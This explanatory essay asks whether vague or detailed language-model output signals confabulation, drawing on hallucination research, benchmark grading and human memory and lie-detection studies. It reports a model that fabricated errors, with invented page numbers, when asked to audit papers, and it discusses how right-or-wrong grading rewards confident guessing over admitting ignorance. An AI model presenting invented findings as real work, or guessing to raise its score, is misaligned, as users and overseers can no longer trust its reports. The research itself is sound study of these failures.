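# Generic text and grounded detail as signs that a language model is confabulating

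## What generic text is taken to show

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text and writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. When a question goes beyond what the program has learned, it often answers anyway, in the same fluent tone. Researchers call many of these answers confabulations, a term borrowed from neurology. Patients with certain kinds of brain damage confabulate when they fill a gap in memory with false stories, without intending to deceive.

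Catching a confabulated answer usually requires checking it against the facts, which takes time and sometimes isn't possible. One possible shortcut is to look at how much detail the answer contains. If a student writes vaguely about a novel's "powerful themes", a teacher may suspect that the student hasn't read it. Readers can similarly suspect a language model of confabulating when its text would fit any similar case.

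### One report, three answers

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) is a report on how scientists use AI, based partly on a survey. Suppose someone gives a language model only the report's title, with no web search, and asks for a comment. Here are three made-up answers it might give.

> Answer A: "This is a timely and thoughtful look at how AI is changing scientific work. Researchers are seeing real gains in productivity, but they also face new challenges."

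> Answer B: "The most striking part is the survey. Of 1,840 scientists, 31% use AI every day, and on average it saves them three and a half hours a week."

> Answer C: "The most striking part is the survey. Of more than 600 scientists, nearly half use AI every day, and on average it saves them nearly seven hours a week."

The figures in Answer C match the report. Those in Answer B match nothing. (The best reply would probably be a fourth one, that the model has not seen the report.)

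Answer B is a hallucination, the broad term for output that is false or unsupported by the source it should rest on, whether that source is the world at large or a single document. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) gives an example involving a single document. A news article reports a company's quarterly revenue as $2.1 billion, below the $2.3 billion that analysts expected. A model's summary keeps the $2.1 billion figure but says the company beat expectations. A reader can spot the error from the article alone.

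A model confabulates when it fills a gap in its knowledge from general patterns and presents the result as known. By that definition, Answer A is as much a confabulation as Answer B, because the model had only a title to go on. Answer A is still true, since Codreanu and colleagues do describe gains in productivity and new bottlenecks, but one would guess both from the title. In *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, a survey of research on hallucination, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a related case called "procedural hallucination", in which every statement in the response is correct only by coincidence, because nothing in the training data supports the response or the reasoning behind it is flawed.

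Even Answer C could be a confabulation, if the model guessed the figures instead of learning them from its training text. Guessing all three correctly would take remarkable luck, but guessing only that "about half use AI every day" would not.

A grounded detail must both depend on and be supported by the case, the source or the model's knowledge. If the survey had found a saving of two hours a week, an answer that took "nearly seven hours" from the report would have said "two hours" instead, while a lucky guess would still have said "nearly seven".

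Generic text is text that would fit many other cases of the same kind. The swap test checks for it by pairing the output with a different but similar case and seeing whether it still fits. Answer A, for example, would fit under the title of almost any other report on AI and research. Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing, an advice page, warns of specific facts smoothed into statements "that could equally apply to many topics". Wikipedia's volunteer editors use such text to judge whether a machine wrote an article, not whether the machine was confabulating.

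Specificity and granularity are also easy to confuse. Specificity is the amount and precision of detail in a text, whether or not the detail is true, so Answers B and C are about equally specific. Granularity is how fine or coarse a reference is. In *Granuscore*, Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues (2026) give the example of the skateboarder Tony Hawk, whose birthplace a speaker can give as San Diego, as California or as the United States. They also distinguish the two properties with the sentence "The skateboarder won the competition". Adding "and set a new record" makes the sentence more specific, but "the skateboarder" is no finer a reference than before.

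### Several meanings of confabulation

Researchers disagree about what confabulation is, and Answer B would not count under some definitions. It clearly counts under the broadest one, which comes from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST's guidance, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), equates confabulation with hallucination and defines it as "confidently stated but erroneous or false content".

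Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, define a confabulation more narrowly, as an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary. Arbitrary means that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that determines the program's random choices. For example, when a model is asked several times, with identical instructions, for the target of the cancer drug Sotorasib, it sometimes gives the right variant of a protein (KRAS G12C) and sometimes a wrong one (G12D). The definition excludes errors that a model repeats every time, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception. Answer B is therefore a confabulation in this sense only if a second try is likely to produce different figures. The paper looks for confabulations using semantic entropy, which measures how much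 the meaning varies across repeated answers.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, nearly reverse this, although Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. They ask a model the same question in 30 paraphrases, varying the instructions and how randomly it picks words. If any attempt produces the correct answer, they call the original error a "semantic illusion", because the knowledge was accessible. They call an error a confabulation only if every attempt fails and the model never admits to being unsure. By this test the Sotorasib error is not a confabulation, because some attempts produce the right answer. The label also depends on the number of attempts, since more paraphrases can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse.

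Other definitions depend on the content of the error. *ReFACT* (2025) uses "confabulation" for fluent, plausible text with subtle factual mistakes, such as the claim that mitochondria produce glucose. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, reserves the word for content that strays from the vocabulary and framing of a proper answer, such as an invented institution or a fabricated mechanism. Marín puts wrong numbers in the right kind of sentence in a separate category, factual error within the frame, which would probably include Answer B.

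Researchers also disagree about the broader term, "hallucination". Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with the word in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error.

All five of these definitions require the output to be wrong, so a study that uses any of them will record Answer A as a success. The gap-filling sense counts Answer A as confabulation, but it is hard to apply because nobody can tell from the outside whether a true sentence came from knowledge or from a guess. Most experiments therefore score truth and treat falsehood as a stand-in for confabulation.

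### Four combinations

Text can be generic or specific, and it can be grounded or ungrounded. All four combinations occur.

| | Grounded | Ungrounded |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | A model has the full report, and an editor wants one line for a newsletter: "AI is making scientists more productive, but it also brings new challenges." | Answer A, from the title alone |
| Specific | Answer C, if the figures come from the report or from training text about it | Answer B |

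A reader can judge the row from the text alone, but the column depends on where the text came from, which the reader usually can't see.

In the top row, the newsletter line and Answer A have practically the same content, although one comes from a model that had the whole report and the other from a model that had only the title. Suppose 95 of every 100 reports on AI at work describe both benefits and problems. A model that writes "there are benefits and problems" about all 100 without reading them will be right 95 times. Being right about this report is therefore no evidence that the model had access to it, and a reader who already knows what such reports are like learns nothing new about this one.

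The bottom row has the same difficulty in a more dangerous form, because answers B and C share their sentences and differ only in the numbers. Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) report a real counterpart in *When Auditors Fabricate*. They planted three errors in each of 150 academic papers: a typo, a reversed claim and an absurd phrase such as "dolphin choir". They gave Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro web links to 60 of the papers and asked it to find the errors. In two small batches the model found 18 of 30. In the larger batches it found 4 of 144 and made up errors in place of the rest, including a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster", phrases that appear in none of the papers. It gave each made-up error a page number, the supposed original wording and a reason for flagging it.

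This result comes from one model and one run per condition. Parekh and colleagues note that they can't tell whether the model was overloaded or silently failed to open the links. Batch size alone looks like a poor explanation, since one of the "small" batches held seven papers and the "large" ones held eight each. If the model never opened the files, the case is very close to Answer B, where a model was asked about documents it had not read and gave a reply full of page references.

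Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report a smaller example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. Each gave a different title, with a university and a year, and none got the title or year right.

### The claim in two forms

The idea that missing detail is a sign of confabulation has a weak form and a strong form. In the weak form, someone who learns only that an answer is generic should think it more likely that the model is confabulating. The strong form adds that someone who learns only that an answer is richly detailed should think it less likely.

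These can sound like the same claim stated twice, and if every answer were either generic or detailed, with nothing in between, they would be. The overall rate of confabulation would then be an average over two groups, and if one group sat above the average the other would have to sit below it. But detail comes in degrees. Take 100 imaginary answers:

- 30 are generic, and 15 of these are confabulated (50%)
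- 40 have moderate detail, and 8 are confabulated (20%)
- 30 are richly detailed, and 12 are confabulated (40%)

The weak form holds because generic answers are worse than the overall rate of 35%. But richly detailed answers are also worse than that rate, so the strong form fails, and a reader would be wrong to trust an answer more because it is detailed.

There is some reason to expect the weak form to hold, because language models learn from text that people wrote, and Ellinger and colleagues note that uncertain people often choose a coarser description, which is still informative but commits them to less. The way students bluff on exams suggests an objection to the strong form. Kalai and colleagues observe that these students are often "overconfident and specific", writing "September 30" where "sometime in autumn" would be safer, and they argue that the usual tests for language models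 reward the same habit. When they asked one model for Kalai's birthday, and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. This is weaker evidence against the strong form than it seems, because the prompt also required a day and a month, so the model could decline to answer but could not give a vaguer date.

A single fabricated audit or dissertation title does not refute the strong form either, because the claim is about probabilities. Testing it requires many answers, with detail and truth scored separately.

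### How studies keep score

Long answers usually mix true and false material, so researchers split them into atomic claims, standalone statements that each carry one piece of information. Answer B contains about five: there was a survey of scientists, it covered 1,840 people, 31% of them use AI daily, AI saves them time, and the saving is three and a half hours a week.

Factual precision is the share of these claims that the evidence supports. *FActScore* (2023) introduced a widely used version that checks each claim against a chosen knowledge source. The evidence supports two of the five claims in Answer B (the survey exists, and AI does save time), so its precision is 40%. Answer C scores 100%, and so does Answer A, whose three checkable claims are that AI is changing scientific work, that productivity is rising and that there are new challenges. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version,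 states explicitly that the method gives every claim equal weight, so "there are new challenges" counts as much as "nearly seven hours a week". Precision also ignores what an answer leaves out, so a model can raise its score by making fewer or vaguer claims.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a detector scores a random false answer as more suspect than a random true one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Suppose a program rates six answers for vagueness from 0 to 10, and a fact-checker then finds that the answers rated 9, 6 and 2 are false and those rated 7, 4 and 1 are true. The 9 is higher than all three true answers' ratings, the 6 is higher than two of them and the 2 is higher than one. The false answer is therefore rated vaguer in six of the nine possible pairs of one false and one true answer, which gives an AUROC of about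 0.67. A value below 0.5 would mean that the false answers tended to be more detailed. Farquhar and colleagues, who use AUROC, point out that it measures how well a detector finds mistakes, which only correlate with confabulation.

Calibration is how closely the confidence a model expresses matches how often it is right. A model that attaches 70% confidence to 200 answers is well calibrated at that level if 140 of them are correct. Wording can also convey confidence. Kim and colleagues count a response as confident whenever it does not openly express uncertainty, and by that rule Answer A is as confident as Answer B, since neither contains a "perhaps". Answer A would even count as well calibrated, because claims that broad are nearly always true. "Sometime in autumn", for example, is more likely to be right than "September 30" because it covers about ninety dates instead of one.

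## Detail in human memory and lie detection

Long before language models existed, psychologists studied how people choose between precise answers like "September 30" and vague ones like "sometime in autumn". Their experiments are a large part of why vagueness seems a plausible sign of missing knowledge.

### Choosing how precise to be

Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, describe a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. A wide estimate is more likely to contain the truth but gives the listener less information, and listeners care a lot about informativeness. In one of their studies, respondents learned that the United Nations had 159 members in 1987, then compared two estimates of that number, "140–150" and "50–300". About 90% preferred 140–150, even though only the wider range contains 159.

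Speakers seem to make a similar compromise. In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, Yaniv and Foster (1997) gave 44 students 42 general-knowledge questions, each with several answer scales, such as century, decade or year for the first transatlantic flight. They told the students to answer as if a friend had asked. The coarsest scale was a single range that always included the truth. On the other scales, the students' answers were right between 37% and 56% of the time, and answers on the finest scale were right as often as those on any of the others. If the students had used the finest scale for every question, they would have been right only about 5% of the time, so they were saving precise answers for questions they knew something about.

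Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002), in *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, tested this more directly. ("Grain size" is the psychologists' term for granularity.) Students at the University of Haifa answered 40 questions twice each, once precisely and once coarsely. For example, they gave both a 2-year and a 10-year interval for the fall of the Berlin Wall. They then went back and chose which of the two answers to submit for each question, imagining that they were expert witnesses before a government committee. The first experiment had 40 students and the next two had 32 each. Students in the third experiment also earned money for correct answers.

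| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often students submitted the precise answer | 41% | 30% | 24% |
| Submitted precise answers that were right | 50% | 55% | 55% |
| Submitted coarse answers that were right | 67% | 59% | 57% |
| Precise answers that were right among those students held back | 21% | 21% | 17% |

The last row is the best evidence for the signal. When students submitted a coarse answer, the precise answer they held back was right only about a fifth of the time, whereas at least half of the precise answers they submitted were right. So a coarse answer did suggest that the student lacked precise knowledge.

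But the coarse answers were right at least as often as the precise ones, so using vagueness to find *false* answers in this data would have worked no better than chance. As with Answer A, a vague answer can be a sign of ignorance and still be true.

In the second experiment, students rated the chance that each answer was right before deciding whether to submit the precise or the coarse one. Their confidence in the precise answer alone predicted 81% of their choices, compared with 70% for always predicting "coarse". They seem to have used a threshold, submitting the precise answer if they felt sure enough of it and the coarse one otherwise. Their confidence wasn't a very good guide to accuracy, though. On average they gave their precise answers a 45% chance of being right, when only 28% were, and even the precise answers they called certain were wrong 31% of the time.

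People also do this when nobody has given them two answers to choose from. Goldsmith and colleagues describe a study by the psychologist Ronald Fisher, whose participants recalled a filmed robbery either soon afterward or 40 days later. Surprisingly, both sets of reports were about 90% accurate and equally long, but two judges who rated how coarse the statements were found the later reports vaguer.

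### Real and suggested memories

Missing detail might also reveal where a memory came from. Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye proposed this in 1981 in their theory of reality monitoring, the process by which people distinguish memories of things they perceived from memories of things they imagined. In their account, memories of perceived events contain more sensory detail and a stronger sense of place and time, while memories of imagined events contain more traces of the thinking that produced them. Descriptions of real events should therefore include more about how things looked and less about what the speaker was thinking than descriptions of imagined ones.

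Schooler, Gerhard and Loftus (1986), in *Qualities of the Unreal*, studied sincere false memories. They showed 175 students slides of a traffic accident. For 90 of the students, one slide included a yield sign. The other 85 saw the same scene without the sign, and later answered a question that mentioned a yield sign in passing. When asked, 68 of the first group and 21 of the second said they had seen the sign, and they described it.

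Sensory properties, such as the sign's color or shape, appeared in 41% of the real memories and 19% of the false ones. The false memories contained more hedges ("I think", "I believe") and more remarks about the student's own thinking. They were also longer, averaging 25 words against 18, so treating length as a sign of a real memory would have been misleading.

The difference in sensory detail fits the theory, but it is little help in judging a single description. The percentages imply that 57 of the 89 descriptions had no sensory detail, and about 17 of those (30%) were false, compared with 24% of all the descriptions. So most people who left out what the sign looked like had seen it. In a later experiment, untrained judges did only slightly better than chance at telling which descriptions were real, but they improved when Schooler and colleagues told them what to look for.

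### Judging lies by detail alone

Liars have a further reason to give little detail. *Verbal Deception and the Model Statement as a Lie Detection Tool* says that they "keep it simple" and avoid anything incriminating, while truth tellers "tell it all". Detail might therefore distinguish lies from truths even when the liar could easily invent more.

In *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) asked whether ordinary people could detect lies better by considering only how detailed a statement is. Their second and third studies used 64 written alibis. Half came from students who had just acted out the theft of an exam and falsely claimed to have been on campus for ordinary reasons. The other half came from students describing what they had really done. Some judges rated how truthful each alibi was, using any clue they liked, while others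 rated only how detailed it was.

The ratings of truthfulness were nearly useless, classifying 50% and 52% of the alibis correctly in the two studies. The ratings of detail classified 65% and 67% correctly, with an AUROC of about 0.71. The researchers set the cut-off for each study using data from the other, so these percentages aren't inflated by choosing the cut-off after seeing the results.

Their sixth study did better still. Interviewers questioned 23 honest and 21 lying participants face to face, scored the detail of each account from 0 to 10, and judged anyone who scored 6 or more to be honest. They were right about 91% of the honest participants and 67% of the liars. So 16 people scored below 6, 14 of them liars, and 28 scored 6 or more, 7 of them liars. Both the weak and strong forms of the claim hold here, since accounts with low detail were more likely to be lies and accounts with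 high detail were less likely to be.

These numbers depend on nearly half the participants being liars. If only 10 people in 100 were lying and the rule worked equally well, it would catch about 7 of the liars but also flag about 8 honest people. Verschuere and colleagues also caution that their truth tellers were describing personal experiences and were willing and able to give specifics. The rule would mistake an honest person with little to report for a liar.

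Replications have supported part of this. *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"* (Zickfeld and Elbæk, 2025) repeated the last two of the nine studies with 549 new participants. Those studies compared judges who used only detail with judges who combined it with three other clues, such as displays of emotion. When judges had an explicit rule for turning a detail score into a verdict, the detail-only group scored 67% and the four-clue group 64.2%, compared with 66.4% and 59.1% in the original study. Without the explicit rule, the detail-only group scored 62.4%, slightly below the four-clue group, so that result failed to replicate. It is therefore uncertain whether ignoring the other clues helps, but every group used detail and every group beat chance.

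A second qualification comes from *Does (Biasing) Nonverbal Information Deteriorate the Accuracy of the Take-the-Best Heuristic* (Lob, Chakir and colleagues, 2024). In its second study, 88 students watched videos of people telling the truth or lying. In one set of videos, liars and truth tellers looked away equally often, and students who judged by detail were right 83.5% of the time, compared with 57.1% for students who judged however they liked. In the other set, the truth tellers tended to look away and the liars tended to look at the interviewer. Students who judged by detail were then right 59.5% of the time, hardly better than the 56.8% for students who judged however they liked.

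Lob and colleagues attribute the drop to misleading eye contact, which people widely but wrongly treat as a sign of honesty. Eye contact may not be the whole explanation, because the two sets also differed in detail. The original interviewers gave truth tellers an average detail score of 7 and liars 3 in the first set, but 6.5 and 4.5 in the second. With this smaller gap, judges would probably have done worse on the second set even if they couldn't see the speakers. Each set also contained only eight videos, so one or two unusual speakers could have changed the results a lot.

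### When false accounts are detailed

Clinical confabulation doesn't fit the pattern well. It is best known from Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that usually follows years of heavy drinking, and it also occurs after some injuries to the front of the brain. Patients who have spent weeks on a hospital ward may describe yesterday's meeting at the office, including who was there and what they argued about. They believe it, and some will try to leave for the next meeting. Other patients give only a brief wrong answer, and only when pressed. These cases show that people with a gap in memory can produce a detailed account, but they don't show how often confabulation is detailed.

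Healthy people can do the same on a smaller scale. Schooler and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a participant remembered a tape recorder that had never existed and described it as "small, black, in a case, with no visible antenna".

Liars can add detail on purpose. Vrij, Fisher and Leal (2022) accept in *How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners* that total detail seems to be the best verbal clue to lying that researchers have found. But they consider it unsuitable for real investigations, because a liar who knows that the interviewer is counting details only has to supply more. They argue this without testing how well liars can do it, but it's hard to see what would stop a liar.

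Their alternative is to look at the kind of detail. One kind, "common knowledge details", closely resembles generic text. These details are stereotyped information about an event, such as "The event had an Oscars theme, so everybody was dressed up". Liars seem to give more of them than truth tellers do. But the clue is weaker than some others, and truth tellers also give common knowledge details when they don't see why anyone would want a full account.

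In the verifiability approach, developed by Galit Nahari, Aldert Vrij and others, analysts count only details that an investigator could check. These include a trip to the shops with a named friend and anything that a security camera or a card payment would have recorded, but not private thoughts. The idea is that liars want to sound detailed but are afraid of being caught, so they avoid details that someone could check.

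In the alibis used by Verschuere and colleagues, trained coders found an average of 8.3 checkable details when the alibi was true and 3.5 when it was false, although individual alibis varied widely. Judges who rated only how checkable each alibi was classified 69% and 70% correctly in the two studies, slightly better than the 65% and 67% for ratings of detail in general.

The bigger advantage may be that the approach is harder for liars to beat. Vrij and colleagues report an experiment in which interviewers told everyone they interviewed to include details that could be checked. The gap between truth tellers and liars grew, because the truth tellers had more such details to add.

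This method relies on the liar's fear that someone will check the details, but it doesn't require anyone to check them. A speaker without that fear could fill an account with checkable falsehoods. In the audit by Parekh and colleagues, Gemini invented errors and gave page numbers for them, so a count of checkable details would have rated them highly.

### What the inference requires of a speaker

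Vagueness reveals missing knowledge only if speakers become vaguer when they are unsure, and people do this only up to a point. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people who knew little about a question often gave answers more precise than their own confidence justified, even when they could choose how precise to be. An answer vague enough for them to be confident in it would have been too uninformative to be worth giving. They could avoid giving either kind of answer when "don't know" was allowed. Without that option, vagueness may be least reliable as a signal when the speaker knows least, which is also when confabulation is most likely.

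The speaker also must not gain by seeming detailed. In the third experiment by Goldsmith and colleagues, a correct coarse answer always earned one shekel and a wrong answer always cost one, but a correct precise answer earned two shekels on half of the questions and five on the other half. The higher reward raised the share of precise answers from 19% to 29%, and students gave them with less confidence.

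| Reward for a correct precise answer | Precise answers that were right | Coarse answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 2 shekels | 65% | 58% |
| 5 shekels | 45% | 56% |

A precise answer was somewhat more likely to be true than a coarse one when the reward for precision was smaller, but less likely when it was larger. This reversal is tentative because each student submitted only about four to six precise answers at each level of reward, but the fall in the accuracy of precise answers from 65% to 45% was statistically significant. The same students were answering the same kinds of questions, and a few extra shekels for precision were enough to make their detailed answers less trustworthy. Detail could also be an unreliable sign of accuracy in a language model if the model doesn't become vaguer when it is unsure, or if it learned in training that detail is rewarded.

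## When missing knowledge should produce vague text

Some early chat programs became vague when they had little information to work with. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a neural network on 20 million pairs of consecutive lines from film subtitles and examined the replies to which it gave the highest probability. For "What is your name?" the top replies were variants of "I don't know" and "Oh, my god!", which ranked well above "My name is Robert". Four stock phrases made up 32% of the program's output in one test, and its replies became duller as the messages became more complex.

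Vague text comes partly from how probability is divided among replies. People have thousands of different names, so a model that doesn't know someone's name gives each one only a small share of the probability. "I don't know" fits almost any question, and its share isn't split up in this way. A model that always picks the most probable reply will therefore tend to pick a generic one when it can't tell which specific reply is right. If it had learned the name, that name would hold most of the probability and the model would pick it. This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect vague text from a model that lacks knowledge.

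The reason weakens if the program chooses its words partly at random, in proportion to their probabilities, as chatbots often do, because it would then often answer with one of the thousands of names. More generally, a model that imitates its training text without knowing anything about the case should be about as detailed as that kind of text usually is. For example, an imitation obituary will include a birth date because obituaries do.

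Kalai and colleagues prove something similar about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Their proof concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a well-calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. The model's errors in their example are exact dates.

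### Measuring how much an answer depends on the case

To make their program less dull, Li and colleagues used a formula that also gives generic text a precise meaning. Let x be the case as the prompt presents it and y the output. Then p(y|x) is the probability that the model produces y for this case, and p(y) is the average probability that it produces y across similar cases. The dependence of y on x is

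log p(y|x) − log p(y)

Statisticians call this quantity pointwise mutual information, and *Pointwise HSIC* (2018) credits it to Church and Hanks in 1989. A score of zero means y is no more likely for this case than for the others, and with base-2 logarithms, each additional point doubles its likelihood relative to them. Generic text scores close to zero. The formula works like a swap test against all similar cases at once, using the model's probabilities instead of a reader's judgment.

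Anton Volkov is an imaginary chemist who was born in Toronto. Two models write short biographies of him. One learned about Volkov from its training text, and the other has only his name and profession. The percentages below are made up, and each is the chance that a biography includes the phrase.

| Phrase | Average chemist | Volkov | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "made important contributions to the field" (either model) | 40% | 40% | 0 |
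| "was born in Toronto" (the model that learned about him) | 1% | 64% | 6 |
| "was born in Moscow" (the model with only his name) | 1% | 32% | 5 |
| "was born on September 30" (the model with only his name) | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0 |

The invented birthplace scores almost as high as the true one because a Russian surname makes "Moscow" much more likely. The score measures how much the output depends on the prompt, not whether the output is true or depends on the facts of Volkov's life. If he had been born in Ottawa, the second model would have written "Moscow" just as often. That model might also write "Toronto" for Volkov only half as often as for other chemists, which would give the true birthplace a score of −1.

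The invented birthday is as specific as the birthplace but scores zero, because a surname gives no hint about a date and the model would write "September 30" equally often for any chemist. So this formula could catch some inventions that a simple measure of detail would miss, but it would not catch inventions that the prompt suggests.

Li and colleagues got such inventions when they ranked replies by a weighted version of the formula. The program now answered "What is your name?" with "Peter" or "Tyler", and "How old are you?" with "Twenty-eight". These replies depend on the question, since "Twenty-eight" is much more likely after a question about age than after most others. But the program had no name or age, so its answers were no better founded than "I don't know", and arguably worse.

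To study details cued by a name, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, generated profiles of 20,000 fictional people, including each person's birth city, university and employer, and trained small models on half of them. They controlled how often a surname determined the other attributes. When surnames carried no information, some standard methods of detecting hallucinations worked well. When a surname determined an attribute 90% of the time, most of the methods did badly. In that setting, a guess based on the surname would usually be right, which helps explain why the wrong guesses were hard to detect.

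The researchers also trained models to reply "I don't know" about unfamiliar people. The models gave this reply less often when surnames were more strongly linked to attributes, and models with a billion parameters were no more robust to this effect than ones with 100 million.

Something similar happens with real facts. Wang and colleagues gave larger models questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's collection of short factual questions, and measured how often the things named in the question and in the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. They tested the full set of detection methods on two of the models. In both, detection got worse as this overlap grew, and most methods did barely better than chance where the overlap was highest. These methods rely on confidence and the model's internal workings rather than the amount of detail, but the results suggest that a strong association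 can make a model both specific and confident when it lacks the fact.

### Vagueness as evidence

If a reader knows only that an answer is generic, the probability that the model confabulated depends on three rates: how often the model is generic when it confabulates, how often it is generic when it has the relevant knowledge, and how often it confabulates overall. Bayes' rule combines these rates to give the probability.

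As an illustration, suppose a model confabulates 20% of its answers. It writes generically in 30% of those and in 10% of the answers that rest on knowledge. Then the probability that a generic answer is confabulated is

(0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80) = 0.06 / 0.14 ≈ 0.43

Now suppose that only 5% of the model's confabulated answers are generic, and leave everything else the same. Per 1,000 answers, the two models compare as follows:

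| | Confabulated | Known | Share confabulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, generic answers | 60 | 80 | 43% |
| First model, specific answers | 140 | 720 | 16% |
| Second model, generic answers | 10 | 80 | 11% |
| Second model, specific answers | 190 | 720 | 21% |

For the first model, a generic answer is more than twice as likely as the average answer to be confabulated. For the second, it is about half as likely, so a reader who distrusted vague answers would be distrusting the more reliable ones. Whether vagueness is evidence for or against confabulation depends only on whether the model is vague more often when it confabulates than when it knows the answer.

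Even for the first model, generic text is a limited sign of confabulation. Most of its generic answers are based on knowledge, and a reader who checked only the generic answers would miss 140 of the 200 confabulations.

### Why right-or-wrong grading favors a guess

Kalai and colleagues point to how developers grade models as a reason a model would behave like the second one. In post-training, the stage after pretraining, developers adjust the model to give better answers. They compare versions on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else.

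Under that rule, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

while "I don't know" always scores zero. The guess is therefore better whenever it has any chance at all. A random guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 tries, which is still better than never. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth uses a ten-point scale, on which they think admitting ignorance may score below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

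Their proof compares guessing with declining to answer. They mention other ways of signaling uncertainty, such as leaving out doubtful details, but don't analyze them formally. The arithmetic is easy to extend to these cases. Suppose a model has narrowed someone's birthday down to autumn and knows nothing more. "September 30" has about a 1 in 90 chance of being right, so its expected score is 0.011. "Sometime in autumn" is certainly true, but if the question asks for a date and the grader marks the answer wrong, it scores zero, which is less than the guess can expect.

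Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 75% the deduction is 3 points. A guess then has an expected score of p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3, which is above zero only if p is above 0.75. That removes the reason to guess, but whether it encourages vague answers depends on how the grader treats them:

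| Grading rule | "September 30" | "Sometime in autumn" | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deduction; vague answers count as wrong | 0.011 | 0 | 0 |
| 3-point deduction; vague answers count as wrong | −2.96 | −3 | 0 |
| 3-point deduction; vague answers count as no answer | −2.96 | 0 | 0 |
| 3-point deduction; half a point for a true vague answer | −2.96 | 0.5 | 0 |

Only the last rule makes the vague answer the best choice. Under the second rule it is the worst of the three, so a model trained that way should admit ignorance instead of becoming vague. Goldsmith and colleagues paid students for correct coarse answers, which is closer to the last rule.

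### How benchmarks treat vague answers

Several recent benchmarks separate wrong answers from missing ones, but they rarely give credit for answers that are true but coarse. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) revised the grading instructions for SimpleQA. In one example, the question is how many citations a paper has, and the correct answer is 120,000. The grader should mark "more than 50k" as not attempted, the same grade "I don't know" receives.

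Other scoring rules can be harsher. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for an incorrect answer and gives zero for a partly correct answer or no answer. If the right figure is 24.8, "25" counts as partly correct and earns zero. But the grading instructions count "1.5" as incorrect when the full version number is "1.5.0", because the answer is "correct but incomplete", so it loses a point. The grading instructions in *Cortex* (2026) similarly count "incomplete" answers as incorrect and answers "too vague to make a factual claim" as not attempted.

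The choice of summary score can also encourage guessing or hedging. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) notes that guessing is the best strategy for ordinary accuracy, which is the share of all questions answered correctly. Measuring the share of attempted questions answered correctly encourages hedging instead.

Results for two OpenAI models show how large the difference can be. Kalai and colleagues report that o4-mini answered 24% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and gave no specific answer to 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and gave no specific answer to 52%. o4-mini is slightly ahead on accuracy alone, but subtracting a point for each wrong answer, as Jackson and colleagues do, would give it a score of −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini a score of −4.

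Models from different companies also varied widely in 2025 in how often they attempted a question. Haas and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro left only 1.1% of their questions unattempted, while Claude Opus 4 left 64.5%. When they did attempt a question, the two models were right about equally often, Gemini 56% of the time and Claude 54%. Vague answers and plain refusals both count as unattempted, so we can't tell from these figures how many of the unattempted answers were vague. Still, the gap makes it unlikely that one rule for interpreting vague answers would suit both models.

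### Objections to the grading argument

The arithmetic shows which answer scores best, but it doesn't establish that grading caused any model's behavior. o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini differ in many ways besides how often they guess.

Guessing also gains very little on some questions. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that a random guess always beats declining to answer on a multiple-choice test, but that on an open question a guess helps only if the model has some information about the answer. A chatbot has almost no chance of guessing the exact title of Kalai's dissertation, so a made-up title and "I don't know" would both score practically zero. Right-or-wrong grading therefore gives the model little reason to invent a title, but no reason to hold back either. A habit of guessing that raises scores on easier questions might carry over to this one.

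In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) raise a more basic objection. They argue that hallucination comes from the design of language models, which continue patterns in text and cannot detect that a fact is missing. In their view, better grading might change how a model phrases its answers, but any "I don't know" would be just another learned pattern. As evidence, they cite their own experiments with an external program that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and blocks the ones that fail. They report that the program prevented all false answers.

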